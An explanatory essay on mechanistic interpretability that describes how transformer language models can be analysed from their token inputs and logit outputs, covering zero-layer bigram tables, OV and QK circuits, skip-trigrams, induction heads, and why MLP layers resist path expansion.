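# Reverse engineering neural networks from their inputs and outputs, and the limits of the method in the middle of a model

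## How a language model works, and why its two ends can be read

Reverse engineering a neural network means working out, from its trained weights, the procedure it uses to turn inputs into outputs. People choose the network's architecture, data and training rule, but training produces the procedure, encoded in millions or billions of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover this procedure. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the aim as a complete specification of the computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. People in the field often compare the work to understanding a compiled program without its source code.

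Much of the early work dealt with images. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), recounts how Zeiler and Fergus found in 2014 that the early layers of an image classifier detected edges, while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. A later research programme called Circuits tried to explain how such detectors connect to one another. Work on language models came afterwards. These models take in text and produce scores for the next piece of text, and people can read both, so one strategy is to start from these two ends and work inward. The fullest early statement of this strategy is *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), from the AI company Anthropic.

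### From tokens to logits

A language model takes in and predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, which engineers set before training starts. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained models of the same class as GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. These models have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 12 layers and about 125 million weights. Leading models are now far larger, but they usually still follow the same general design, called the transformer.

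The model first looks up a vector for each token. Each token has a number in the vocabulary, so it can be written as a one-hot vector, a list of 50,257 entries that are all 0 except for a 1 at that number. The embedding matrix, W_E, has one column per token, and multiplying it by the one-hot vector picks out that token's column. In a model of this size, the column is a list of 768 numbers. Some models also add a vector for the token's position in the sequence.

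Those 768 numbers are the initial value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps and updates at every token position. Each later component reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, computes something from the result, and adds its output back. No component overwrites the stream, though one can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far.

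Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information from one position to another. For each position i it computes a set of weights A_ij over the positions j up to and including i. The weights add up to 1, and the head adds this to the stream at position i:

h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

Here x_j is the stream at position j. The matrix W_V selects what to copy from x_j, and W_O determines where in the stream at i it is added. The weights come from comparing a "query" vector computed at i with a "key" vector computed at each j, so a head draws most heavily on the positions whose keys match its query. Oskin's models have 12 heads in every layer.

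An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It computes W_out g(W_in x), where W_in expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, the function g acts on each of the 3,072 separately, and W_out reduces the result to 768. The outputs of g are the layer's neurons. A common choice of g is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without g, the two matrices would multiply into one, and the layer would be a single linear map.

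After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per token, turns the final vector into 50,257 scores called logits. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, giving a probability for every possible next token. Only differences between logits affect these probabilities, so adding 5 to every logit changes nothing. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the training text.

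### Features, bases and superposition

As a model turns tokens into logits, it represents properties of the input or of the coming output, which researchers call features. It usually represents a feature as a direction in the space of its internal vectors, and the feature's strength on a given input is how far the vector extends along that direction. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives examples such as "this text is Python code" and "this token is the final token in the phrase 'Eiffel Tower'".

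Olah (2022) admits in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that a satisfying definition of a feature is surprisingly hard to find. If a feature must be something a person can put into words, then features that people do not understand are excluded. If any function of the input counts, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car", which seems wrong, because only "car" corresponds to a real regularity in the world. Olah leans towards calling features whatever independent units a network's representation decomposes into, which is vaguer but possibly closer to the truth.

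A basis is a choice of axes for a space of vectors. Suppose a vector of two numbers represents each noun, with "plural" as the direction (0.71, 0.71) and "feminine" as the direction (0.71, −0.71). A noun that is both plural and feminine is then at (1.41, 0). The second number is zero because the two features cancel there, but someone looking at that number alone might conclude that it is unused. Measured along the two feature directions instead, the same vector is (1, 1), one unit of each feature, which is easy to understand.

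The space in that example has enough dimensions for its features. In superposition, a model stores more features than its space has dimensions, so they have to overlap. For example, a model can store three features in a plane as arrows of length 1 at 120° to each other. When only the first is active, measuring along its direction gives 1, and measuring along either of the others gives −0.5, a false reading that a ReLU would clip to zero. When the first two are active together, each reads only 0.5. The scheme works as long as few features are active at a time, but no set of axes can give every feature its own axis.

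### Coordinates that could have been otherwise

Unlike in the noun example, we aren't given the feature directions for the residual stream. The 768 coordinates the computer stores don't help us find them, because the coordinate system is arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues say that the stream has no privileged basis. If we rotated the stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before.

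Rotating the stream changes the stored numbers without changing the prediction. For example, suppose that in a two-dimensional stream the embedding of "Barack" is (3, 1) and the row of W_U for "Obama" is (2, −1). The logit for "Obama" after "Barack" is their dot product, 6 − 1 = 5. After a quarter turn, the embedding becomes (−1, 3) and the row becomes (1, 2), so the logit is still −1 + 6 = 5. In general, for a rotation matrix Q, W_E becomes Q W_E and W_U becomes W_U Q^T, where Q^T is the reverse rotation. Every other matrix that writes to or reads from the stream changes in the same way, so Q^T cancels Q wherever a component reads.

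Models rescale the stream before each component reads it, which could break the invariance to rotation. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos and colleagues, 2024) proves that the invariance still holds when the rescaling only divides by the vector's overall size, an operation called RMSNorm, because rotation doesn't change that size. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal and so breaks the symmetry, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Moving the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices gives an equivalent model with the symmetry intact. *SliceGPT* uses this symmetry to shrink models by rotating the stream so that its least important directions line up with coordinates, then deleting those coordinates. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method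 around the same rotational freedom.

Two training runs can end up with unrelated axes. Oskin took two models that differed only in their random seed, aligned them by their read-outs (the directions that W_U reads), and compared the directions in which each held its concepts in the layers between. These were 89.7° apart on average, compared with 91.4° for random orientations and about 20° for the same measurement within a single model. So the task had constrained the output end of both models fairly well, but not the directions inside them. This is what the algebra would suggest, though the comparison covers only one pair of small models and would be worth repeating at a larger scale.

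The coordinates are not entirely arbitrary, because rotating them can affect training even though it leaves the finished model's behaviour unchanged. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports an experiment on a small matrix-recovery problem, run with the same data and starting point in different rotated coordinates. Plain gradient descent reached the same answer up to rounding error. Adam, the optimizer behind most language models, reached an answer that differed by about a third of its size, because it adjusts its step for each coordinate separately. Nanda's glossary accordingly treats how privileged a basis is as a matter of degree. Even so, Adam's arithmetic doesn't give coordinate 412 a meaning that a person could look up.

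ReLU, by contrast, acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons' axes are special and cannot be rotated freely. For example, applying ReLU to (1, −1) gives (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by a quarter circle first gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that having special axes makes individual neurons more likely to mean something on their own. But Elhage and colleagues report limited success in finding neurons they could interpret, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

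### A weight means nothing until one knows what it connects

Anyone can inspect every weight, activation and gradient in a neural network, but it is hard to determine what the values represent. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) calls this the problem of contextualization. For example, finding that the weight from neuron 341 to neuron 1,207 is 0.8 is uninformative until we know what the two neurons represent. Similarly, Olah points out that the line of code y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what x and y are.

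Voss and colleagues, who worked on the image classifier InceptionV1, observe that researchers have long printed pictures of the first-layer weights of such networks but rarely looked at the weights of any other layer. This is because the first layer connects directly to the red, green and blue channels of the image, so one side of each weight already has a known meaning. For deeper layers, Voss and colleagues generated an image that strongly excites each neuron and used it as something like an automatic variable name. The method is limited by how well each image describes its neuron, and the description is poor when a neuron responds to several unrelated things.

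In a language model, the embedding matrix W_E is in the same position as those first-layer weights. Each of its entries connects a known input token to an unlabeled coordinate of the residual stream, while each entry of the unembedding matrix W_U connects one of those coordinates to a known output token.

### What counts as an endpoint

Tokens and logits differ from everything between them because something outside the trained weights fixes what each of their coordinates stands for. A set of quantities like this, at the start or finish of a network's computation, is called an endpoint. At the input, the tokenizer fixes the meaning. Entry 5,000 of the one-hot vector stands for one particular string, which anyone can look up in the tokenizer's file. At the output, the training task fixes the meaning, because training scores the model on whether logit 5,000 rises where that same string comes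 next. Nobody has to study the model first to learn what these coordinates stand for. An endpoint also can't be rotated the way the stream can, because the tokenizer never supplies a mixture of 0.6 "cat" and 0.8 "the".

The table compares the inputs and outputs with the quantities in between, for a model the size of Oskin's. The third column follows Elhage and colleagues.

| Quantity | What one coordinate is | Does the architecture favour these axes? | Can one name the coordinate before analysis? |
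|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | one vocabulary item | Yes | Yes |
| Residual stream | one of 768 numbers | No | No |
| Queries, keys and values | one of 64 numbers in a head | No | No |
| Attention pattern | a pair of positions | Yes | Partly |
| MLP neurons | one of 3,072 numbers | Yes | No |
| Logits | one vocabulary item | Yes | Yes |

The attention pattern is only partly readable. Each entry clearly shows how strongly one position draws on another, such as position 9 on position 4. It is harder to tell what position 4 contains by that point, because earlier layers may have added material from other positions to it.

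### The model with no layers

The two ends meet in what Elhage and colleagues call the zero-layer transformer. It has an embedding and an unembedding and nothing else, so the whole model is one product of matrices:

T = W_U W_E

W_U and W_E are each half readable, because one side of each matrix is labeled by tokens and the other by the stream's unnamed coordinates. Multiplying them sums over the unnamed coordinates and leaves a table, T, with a row and a column for every token. Each entry is the logit for one token given that another has just occurred. Rotating the stream changes W_U and W_E but not T, so T describes only what the model does, not how it stores it.

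Such a model has no attention heads, so no information reaches a position from earlier ones, and it must predict the next token from the current token alone. The best it can do is match how often each token follows another in the training text. Pairs of neighbouring tokens are called bigrams, and the ideal T approximates the logarithm of the bigram probabilities. In larger models the same product is one contribution among many, called the "direct path". Elhage and colleagues find that it often helps with pairs that general rules of grammar don't predict, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

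They also warn that the word "unembedding" can mislead, because W_U does not undo W_E. If it did, the zero-layer model would predict that every token repeats itself. Some models, including Oskin's, use the same numbers for both matrices. With no layers in between, this would be a handicap because T would have to be symmetric. "Barack" after "Obama" would get the same logit as "Obama" after "Barack", even though the two names nearly always come in one order.

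With 50,257 tokens, T has about 2.5 billion entries, but W_U and W_E together hold at most 77 million numbers when the stream is 768 wide. The model therefore cannot set each entry independently, and some entries will be by-products of others. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026, Transformer Circuits Thread) describes an example from a one-layer model with 4,096 tokens and a stream of 256 dimensions. After "IN", a fragment of words in capitals, the direct path gives its highest score to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. When this entry affects the prediction, it makes it worse, but the effect is usually very small because other paths through the model outweigh it. The entry is readable, since it concerns only "IN" and "utions", but it isn't useful knowledge. The large entries in such a table therefore include both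 useful knowledge and by-products like this one.

### Some awkward inputs and outputs

Nanda's glossary calls inputs and outputs "inherently interpretable (hopefully!)", and the hedge is needed because some tokens mean little on their own. Tokenizers often attach the space before a word to the word itself, so that " Ralph" in the middle of a sentence is one token. At the start of a paragraph, where there is no space, the same name may be split into two tokens, "R" and "alph". The token "R" has a fixed identity, but it isn't a name or a word. Elhage and colleagues found attention heads that partly specialise in handling these splits. At an "R", they draw on an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". The problem is worse in scripts with many characters. In the model that Turner and colleagues trained, some tokens are only the first bytes of a Chinese, Japanese or Korean character, which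 no reader would recognise.

Tokens at the output end can also be fragments of words. One of the patterns that Elhage and colleagues found raises the logit of "nes" after "K" when "Israel" occurs earlier in the text. The pattern is hard to interpret without recognizing the start of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. The tokenizer establishes which string each coordinate stands for at either end, but that string may not be a unit of meaning. When a word spans several tokens, the model has to assemble it somewhere past the embedding, so the assembled word is a feature of the middle and has no entry in any file.

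Pixels also count as endpoints under the definition above, because the image format fixes what each one records. That is why first-layer weights make sensible pictures. But a single pixel is only the brightness of one colour at one spot, and it contains almost nothing that a person would give as a reason for seeing a dog, whereas a token is often already part of an explanation. A picture of weights can therefore be hard to interpret even when we can name what is on both sides of it. When Voss and colleagues multiplied weights together across several layers of InceptionV1, they got smooth shapes reminiscent of electron orbitals, and they say it is not clear how to interpret them.

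A class label has the reverse problem. The output "car" of an image classifier is easy to understand, and the training data determines what its score measures, which is how likely it is that whoever labelled the images would have written "car". But the label doesn't show what the score is based on, which might be the wheels or the road underneath. The classifier also has to reduce everything it computed about the image to scores for a fairly short list of labels. A language model gives tens of thousands of scores at every position in the text, which provides much more information to work backwards from.

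### The argument for starting at the ends

With these parts in place, the case for the strategy comes down to a short argument:

1. The ends have known meaning.
2. The computation between them can be written as steps or paths that begin and finish in those known quantities.
3. The steps are simple enough, and few enough, for a person to understand.

If all three hold, a person can understand the network without first naming anything in its middle. The first premise is the safest, provided "meaning" amounts to the reference just described. The second holds exactly for the zero-layer model. Olah says it also holds in some very special cases, including transformers with attention heads but no MLP layers, but fails in most networks. The third is partly a claim about people, and 2.5 billion entries is already a lot for a person to take in.

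The second and third premises are easy to satisfy separately. If we treat the entire network as one enormous step from tokens to logits, the second is trivially true, but the third is hopeless. If we divide the computation into single multiplications, each step is simple and the third looks better, but the steps now begin and end in coordinates with no known meaning. The strategy needs a way to divide the computation that satisfies both premises at once, and people can only find out whether a given network allows one by trying.

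Testing alone can fully describe the zero-layer model. Running it on each of the 50,257 tokens and recording the logits gives T. But there are 2.5 billion possible two-token inputs and about 10^47 ten-token inputs, so any real model can only be tested on a sample. Olah argues that the weights, like a program's code, are a finite description of what the network does on all of those inputs, if one can understand them. Barez and colleagues add that a model might behave well under test for reasons that would not carry over to other situations, and that safety measures that look only at behaviour are weak against this. Still, testing takes few resources and works on models of any size.

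The other alternative is to start inside the network by cataloguing features. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Barez and colleagues note that by mid-2024 it had been run on models with billions of parameters. Olah suspects that finding such understandable units is the field's central task. With a catalogue, researchers can name what they find in the middle of the model, but they must then show that the names are right. Starting from the inputs and outputs avoids this step for as long as the algebra remains workable.

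In practice, researchers mix the two. Turner and colleagues say they chose a one-layer model partly because its tokens and logits have a "trivially interpretable basis", so they only had to find features in the MLP layer.

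## Multiplying the weights through from token to token

The zero-layer model is readable because the product W_U W_E is a table with tokens on both sides, with the unnamed coordinates in between summed over. Attention heads add more matrices between W_U and W_E. Elhage and colleagues found a way to multiply these through too, which turns a model with heads into more tables of this kind. Their models had one or two attention layers and no MLP layers, typically with 12 heads per layer and 64 numbers per head.

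### Expanding one layer of attention

An attention head does two separable jobs. Its pattern A decides how to mix the positions, and the matrix W_OV = W_O W_V decides what happens to the vectors it moves. We can write the head as A ⊗ W_OV, which means "mix the positions according to A and multiply each vector by W_OV". With Id for an operation that changes nothing, a one-layer attention-only model is a product of three factors, for the unembedding, the heads and the embedding:

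T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

The first Id in the middle bracket is the residual stream, which carries the embedding past the heads unchanged. Now multiply out the bracket, just as a(1 + b)c becomes ac + abc:

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

This step, called the path expansion, turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum in which each term is a complete route from an input token to an output logit. With 12 heads there are 13 terms, one for the direct path (the zero-layer model's table again) and one for each head. The expansion is exact, so both formulas give the same logits. It also avoids having to read the residual stream at some depth, which is what the logit lens tries to do.

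The formulas leave out biases and layer normalization. One can fold both into the weights, except for the normalization's division by the vector's size. That division multiplies all the terms that pass through it at a given position by the same factor, so their relative sizes don't change.

### Two tables for each head

The matrix W_U W_OV W_E, which Elhage and colleagues call the head's OV circuit, has a column for each token the head might attend to (give a large weight to) and a row for each token the model might predict. If the entry in the "Paris" column and the "France" row were 3, then attending fully to "Paris" would raise the logit of "France" by 3.

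The pattern A also comes from the tokens. Before the softmax, the score that position i gives to position j is

t_i^T (W_E^T W_QK W_E) t_j

where t_i and t_j are the one-hot vectors at the two positions and W_QK = W_Q^T W_K. The matrix in brackets is the QK circuit. It is a second token-by-token table, and its entries determine how strongly each token attends to each earlier one. A few heads mostly ignore this table and attend by position, for example to whatever token came just before.

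Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify studying the two tables separately, even though the model uses them together. They imagine running the model once on a text, recording every attention pattern, and then running it again with those patterns held fixed, or "frozen". The second run is linear, so the logits are a sum of OV columns weighted by the recorded attention. The QK tables explain how those weights arose, and the OV tables explain their effect on the logits. However, the frozen patterns belong to one text, and changing a word may change where the real model attends.

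### Skip-trigrams and their bugs

Together, the two tables describe each head as a large collection of rules about three tokens. In each rule, the current token, called the destination, attends back to an earlier source token, and the head then changes the logit of some output token. Elhage and colleagues call such a rule a skip-trigram and write it as "source … destination output", because any number of tokens may lie between the source and the destination. One example is "keep … in mind". Another is "lambda … \lambda", a learned rule that a Greek letter used earlier in a document is likely to follow a backslash in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

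The factored form of these rules causes predictable mistakes. Suppose one head handles both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". "In" and "at" each attend to "keep" with weight 0.5, and the OV table adds 2 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay" when the head attends fully to "keep". The head's contribution is the product of the two numbers:

| Continuation | Attention to "keep" | OV entry | Change in logit | Correct phrase? |
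|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in mind | 0.5 | 2 | +1 | Yes |
| keep … in bay | 0.5 | 2 | +1 | No |
| keep … at bay | 0.5 | 2 | +1 | Yes |
| keep … at mind | 0.5 | 2 | +1 | No |

The two wrong continuations gain exactly as much as the right ones. A gain of 1 makes a token about 2.7 times as probable relative to tokens the head doesn't affect, so the effect isn't trivial. This head can't raise the right continuations without also raising the wrong ones, because the attention weight depends on the source and the destination, the OV entry depends on the source and the output, and neither depends on "in" and "mind" together.

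Other parts of the model can partly repair the damage. The direct path could subtract 1 from "bay" after "in", but this would lower "bay" after every "in", including in texts without "keep". A second head could take over one of the two phrases, but this would use up a head. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the bug is worth tolerating. They found many bugs of this kind in the expanded tables but did not measure how much these bugs reduce prediction accuracy. Still, someone who saw only the model's outputs would struggle to explain why it ever favours "keep at mind", while the reason is immediately visible in the two tables.

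### What is in the tables

Most heads in the one-layer models use much of their capacity for copying. When a head attends to a token, its OV table raises the logit of that token and, to a lesser extent, of similar ones. The QK table restricts this to places where the token could plausibly come next. This copying is a crude form of in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier text to improve its later predictions.

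A zero entry doesn't show that a relationship is missing, because another head may already be handling it. One also can't compare QK entries across destination tokens, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores for the same destination.

The tables are also very large. Each has about 2.5 billion entries, as many as the zero-layer model's, and a 12-head layer has 24 of them. The entries are even less independent than in that model, because a head passes everything through 64 numbers, so about 6.4 million numbers determine a whole OV table. This helps a computer process the table more than it helps a person understand it. Elhage and colleagues mostly searched for large entries and looked for statistics that would summarise the rest.

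Their main statistic uses eigenvalues. An eigenvector of an OV table is a mixture of tokens whose effect on the logits is the same mixture, scaled by a number called the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is positive, the tokens in the mixture tend to promote themselves and each other. For example, plural words might raise the logits of plural words. A random table has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a strong excess of positive ones is evidence of copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were significantly copying, which agreed with visual inspection.

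The measure can mislead, as its inventors point out. Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, "cat" and "dog". Attending to "cat" raises "cat" by 4 and lowers "dog" by 1, while attending to "dog" raises "cat" by 5 and lowers "dog" by 1. Both eigenvalues are positive, at about 2.6 and 0.4, yet the head lowers "dog" whenever it attends to "dog". Positive eigenvalues guarantee only that attending to a token raises that same token on average across the vocabulary.

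Elhage and colleagues say that whether we fully understand one-layer attention-only models depends on what one means by understanding. They compare their understanding to that of someone who looks at the weights of a giant linear regression, or who knows what it means to query a large database. There is "no longer any algorithmic mystery", because the computation divides into simple steps that begin and end in tokens, but the tables contain too many of these steps for anyone to hold in their head. That assessment seems right, and it applies even to the easiest model that has attention.

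### Two layers and three ways to combine heads

Adding a second attention layer adds a second bracket to the product:

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h2 A^h2 ⊗ W_OV^h2) · (Id + Σ_h1 A^h1 ⊗ W_OV^h1) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

Here h1 runs over the heads of the first layer and h2 over those of the second. Multiplying out gives the direct path, a term for each of the 24 heads, and a new kind of term for each of the 144 pairs of heads:

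(A^h2 A^h1) ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1 W_E)

A second-layer head can move information that a first-layer head has already moved. Elhage and colleagues call this V-composition, because the first head's output enters the second head's value vectors. The pair behaves like one extra head, a "virtual attention head", with its own attention pattern and OV table. For instance, if both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back.

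The output of a first-layer head can also influence where a second-layer head attends. In Q-composition, it enters the query at the destination, so the query can depend on earlier context. In K-composition, it enters the key at the source, so the key can match on something other than the source's own token. Neither reduces to a virtual head, since both change the attention pattern. Seeing their effects requires expanding the second layer's QK circuit. The query and key sides each have 13 routes, one through each of the 12 first-layer heads and one straight from the embedding, so each attention score in a second-layer head is a sum of 13 × 13 = 169 terms.

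Fortunately, most of these terms can be small. Elhage and colleagues estimated how much two heads compose by multiplying their matrices and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of the two separately. For K-composition the measure is

‖W_QK^h2 W_OV^h1‖ / (‖W_QK^h2‖ ‖W_OV^h1‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They then subtracted the value expected for random matrices. In one two-layer model, they originally found only K-composition, and only between a single first-layer head and a few second-layer heads. This was partly wrong. A bug in their software had computed a different quantity, one that happened to respond strongly to the pattern they were looking for. The corrected figures kept the main finding but revealed more composition, including two second-layer heads that also rely on a first-layer head attending to the last several tokens. So even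 in a model this small, the wiring was less tidy than it first looked.

### Induction heads

The second-layer heads in that model turned out to be induction heads. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and predicts that this token will come next. If there is no earlier occurrence, it attends to a special token at the start of the text and does almost nothing.

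Suppose that a tokenizer splits the name "Dursley" into "Durs" and "ley", which stand at positions 2 and 3 of a story, and that "Durs" appears again at position 40. The model can complete the name as follows:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at position 3 attends to position 2 and copies "Durs" into the stream there. Position 3 now holds "ley" together with a record that "Durs" came before it.
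2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 40 forms a query from "Durs". Its key at position 3 comes from the copied record of "Durs", so the two match and the head attends to position 3.
3. The head's OV circuit copies what it finds there and raises the logit of "ley".

The second step depends on K-composition. Without it, the query for "Durs" could match only positions that contain "Durs", and copying from those would predict "Durs" again. The previous-token head shifts the keys by one place, so the query matches the position after an earlier "Durs" instead.

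This mechanism can also be written in terms of tokens alone. The relevant part of the attention score is t_i^T (W_E^T W_QK W_OV^h1 W_E) t_(j−1), where h1 is the previous-token head. The product in parentheses is another token-by-token table, which relates the current token to the token just before the source. For an induction head, its entries should be large where the two tokens are the same. The analysis therefore doesn't require naming the directions in which the model stores "the previous token was Durs", even though that record exists only in the middle of the model.

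Elhage and colleagues checked this account in two ways. They first gave the model a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. Grammar and common phrases are useless on such text, but the induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current one, so they had not merely learned which tokens often go together in English. The test is good evidence of what the heads do on text very unlike the training data, but not of how they do it.

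The second check concerns the mechanism. If the account is right, the K-composition table must match identical tokens and the OV table must copy, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads scored extremely high on both. The sign of the eigenvalues was a real test even though the researchers had picked these heads for their large K-composition, because a large product of matrices can just as well have negative eigenvalues.

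They also checked whether they had been right to ignore the 144 virtual heads, which might matter together even if each one is small. Removing these terms is awkward because they exist only in the expanded equation, not as separate quantities in the running model. The solution was to run the model several times:

1. Run the model normally and record every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns frozen. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. Only the direct path now reaches the logits.
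3. Run it once more with the same patterns, again saving each head's new output, but add the outputs saved in step 2. The logits now include the direct path and all the single-head terms.
4. Repeat with the outputs saved in step 3, which brings in the paths through two heads.

The drop in the model's prediction error from one run to the next measures how much each length of path contributes. Paths through two heads contributed little, and most of the benefit from single heads came from those in the second layer. Because the attention patterns were frozen, this result applies only to V-composition. The recorded patterns still included the effects of the K-composition behind the induction heads.

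Induction heads also matter in large language models. Elhage and colleagues report that these models form many of them, again through K-composition with a previous-token head.

### Too many paths

With attention frozen, a path through a layer either goes through one of its H heads or skips the layer, so a model with L attention layers has (1 + H)^L paths from tokens to logits. For two layers of 12 heads this is 13² = 169, the 1 + 24 + 144 terms counted above. For twelve layers of 12 heads, as in GPT-2 small, it is about 2.3 × 10^13. Inspecting one path per second would take over 700,000 years, and each path has its own table of 2.5 billion entries. This count excludes the paths needed to explain the attention patterns. The scores of a head in the twelfth layer have 13^11 routes on the query side and as many on the key side, which makes roughly 3 × 10^24 pairs.

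The count overstates the problem if nearly all of the paths are negligible, as the 144 virtual heads were in one two-layer model. But I don't think we can assume that long paths stay negligible in larger models. Elhage and colleagues expect virtual heads to matter more there, because there are so many of them and because an ordinary head is a large unit to devote to a small job such as tracking the tense of a passage.

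One response is to give up on complete paths and read one head at a time. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, a 2024 paper, does this for large language models by examining parts of each head's OV table. A head that copies certain tokens should have large entries on the diagonal of the part that covers those tokens, and the rows for countries might show that a head retrieves some fact about countries. One still has to choose which rows to examine, since a vocabulary of V tokens has 2^V subsets. This approach also treats a head deep in the model as if it read raw embeddings, although earlier layers have added a great deal to the stream.

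In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) applied skip-trigrams to GPT-2 small by replacing tokens with features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head and used the weights to find pairs of input features that switch each output feature on. In the first layer the input features correspond to tokens, and one feature there follows the rule "If … then". About 100 such rules described a majority of features well, but the fit got worse in higher layers. The test was also fairly easy, because the rules only had to distinguish a feature's strongest activations from cases where the feature was completely off.

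Their method did find that over a quarter of first-layer features had "absence rules", in which an earlier word suppresses the feature. For example, "speaks" might normally promote "English" after the name of a Canadian city, but not after "Montreal". People who look only at a feature's strongest examples would probably miss these rules, because the rules keep the feature off.

### Why MLP layers do not expand

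Path expansion works because applying a matrix to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and adding the results. ReLU and similar functions don't have this property. If one path adds 2 to a neuron's input and another adds −3, the neuron receives −1 and outputs 0. Applying ReLU to each path separately and adding the results would give 2, so the neuron's output doesn't divide into a share for each path.

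The expansion still works on either side of the neurons. In a one-layer model, W_in W_E gives the effect of each current token on each neuron's input, and W_in W_OV W_E gives the effect of each token that a head attends to. After the last MLP layer, W_U W_out gives the effect of each neuron on each logit. So a neuron next to both the tokens and the logits has one table for its input and another for its output, and a person only has to work out what the neuron does in between. In a deeper model, MLP layers feed into other MLP layers, so most neurons lose this advantage.

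This affects most of the model. With a stream of width d, an attention layer's four matrices hold 4d² weights and an MLP layer's two matrices hold 8d², two thirds of the total. Elhage and colleagues add that many heads interact with MLP layers, so their method can explain less than the remaining third of a normal model.

Freezing partly avoids the problem. *TensorLens* (2026) writes an entire transformer, including MLP layers and normalization, as one linear operator that depends on the input. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a stream of width 768, this operator has about 590 billion entries. It is useful for describing what the model did on one text, but it lacks the main advantage of the OV and QK tables, which is that they hold for every text.

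### Replacing the MLP layer with one that expands

Another option is to change the network. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied layers in which each neuron multiplies two linear readings of the stream instead of applying ReLU to one:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Products of sums expand, since (a + b)(c + d) = ac + ad + bc + bd, so the contributions of different paths separate again, but each term now involves a pair of paths.

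For any chosen output direction, the layer computes x^T Q x, where the matrix Q comes directly from the weights and has an entry for every pair of inputs. Splitting Q into its eigenvectors v_i, with eigenvalues λ_i, turns the output into a sum of squares:

x^T Q x = Σ_i λ_i (v_i · x)²

In a small classifier of handwritten digits, Pearce and colleagues took the output direction for each digit from the unembedding and used the embedding to draw the eigenvectors as images. For the digit 5, the two most important eigenvectors responded to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different places. Working from both ends succeeded here across an MLP layer, but the network had only one such layer.

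In a six-layer language model trained on simple stories, they found a circuit that handles negation. One of its output features raises words like "good" when the current token is a negation such as "not" and the model was otherwise about to favour words like "bad". Call the strengths of these two conditions n and b. The layer needs to compute something like their product, which is zero unless both are present, and

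nb = ¼(n + b)² − ¼(n − b)²

So one would expect one positive and one negative eigenvalue of about the same size. The two that stood out were 0.62 and −0.66. A reconstruction using only their two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation, and 0.76 where the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, but across three language models, two-eigenvector approximations of most features had a correlation above 0.75 with the true activation when the feature was active.

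The features in the negation circuit came from sparse autoencoders, because the layer is too far from either end of the model to label its inputs and outputs with tokens. The weights show exactly how the layer combines its features, but the names of those features still depend on a sample of text.

In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025), Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues stacked three bilinear layers in a classifier of house-number photographs and analysed the stack as a single object. They could delete about 70% of its internal dimensions without losing accuracy. The first two layers were almost linear, which let the researchers trace each digit from the output back to a recognisable picture. The classifier was right 85.4% of the time, against 87.3% for a similar network with ReLU. This was an unusually favourable case, and the researchers expect deeper models with more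 complicated interactions to be harder to interpret.

Each bilinear layer can double the number of inputs multiplied together in a single term, so the difficulty grows quickly. Three layers allow products of up to eight inputs, and twelve allow up to 4,096. Nobody can write out all of these terms, but some questions don't require it. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) made attention polynomial too, by replacing the softmax with a product of two linear patterns. They could then use the weights alone to measure how similar two networks are, working through one layer at a time.

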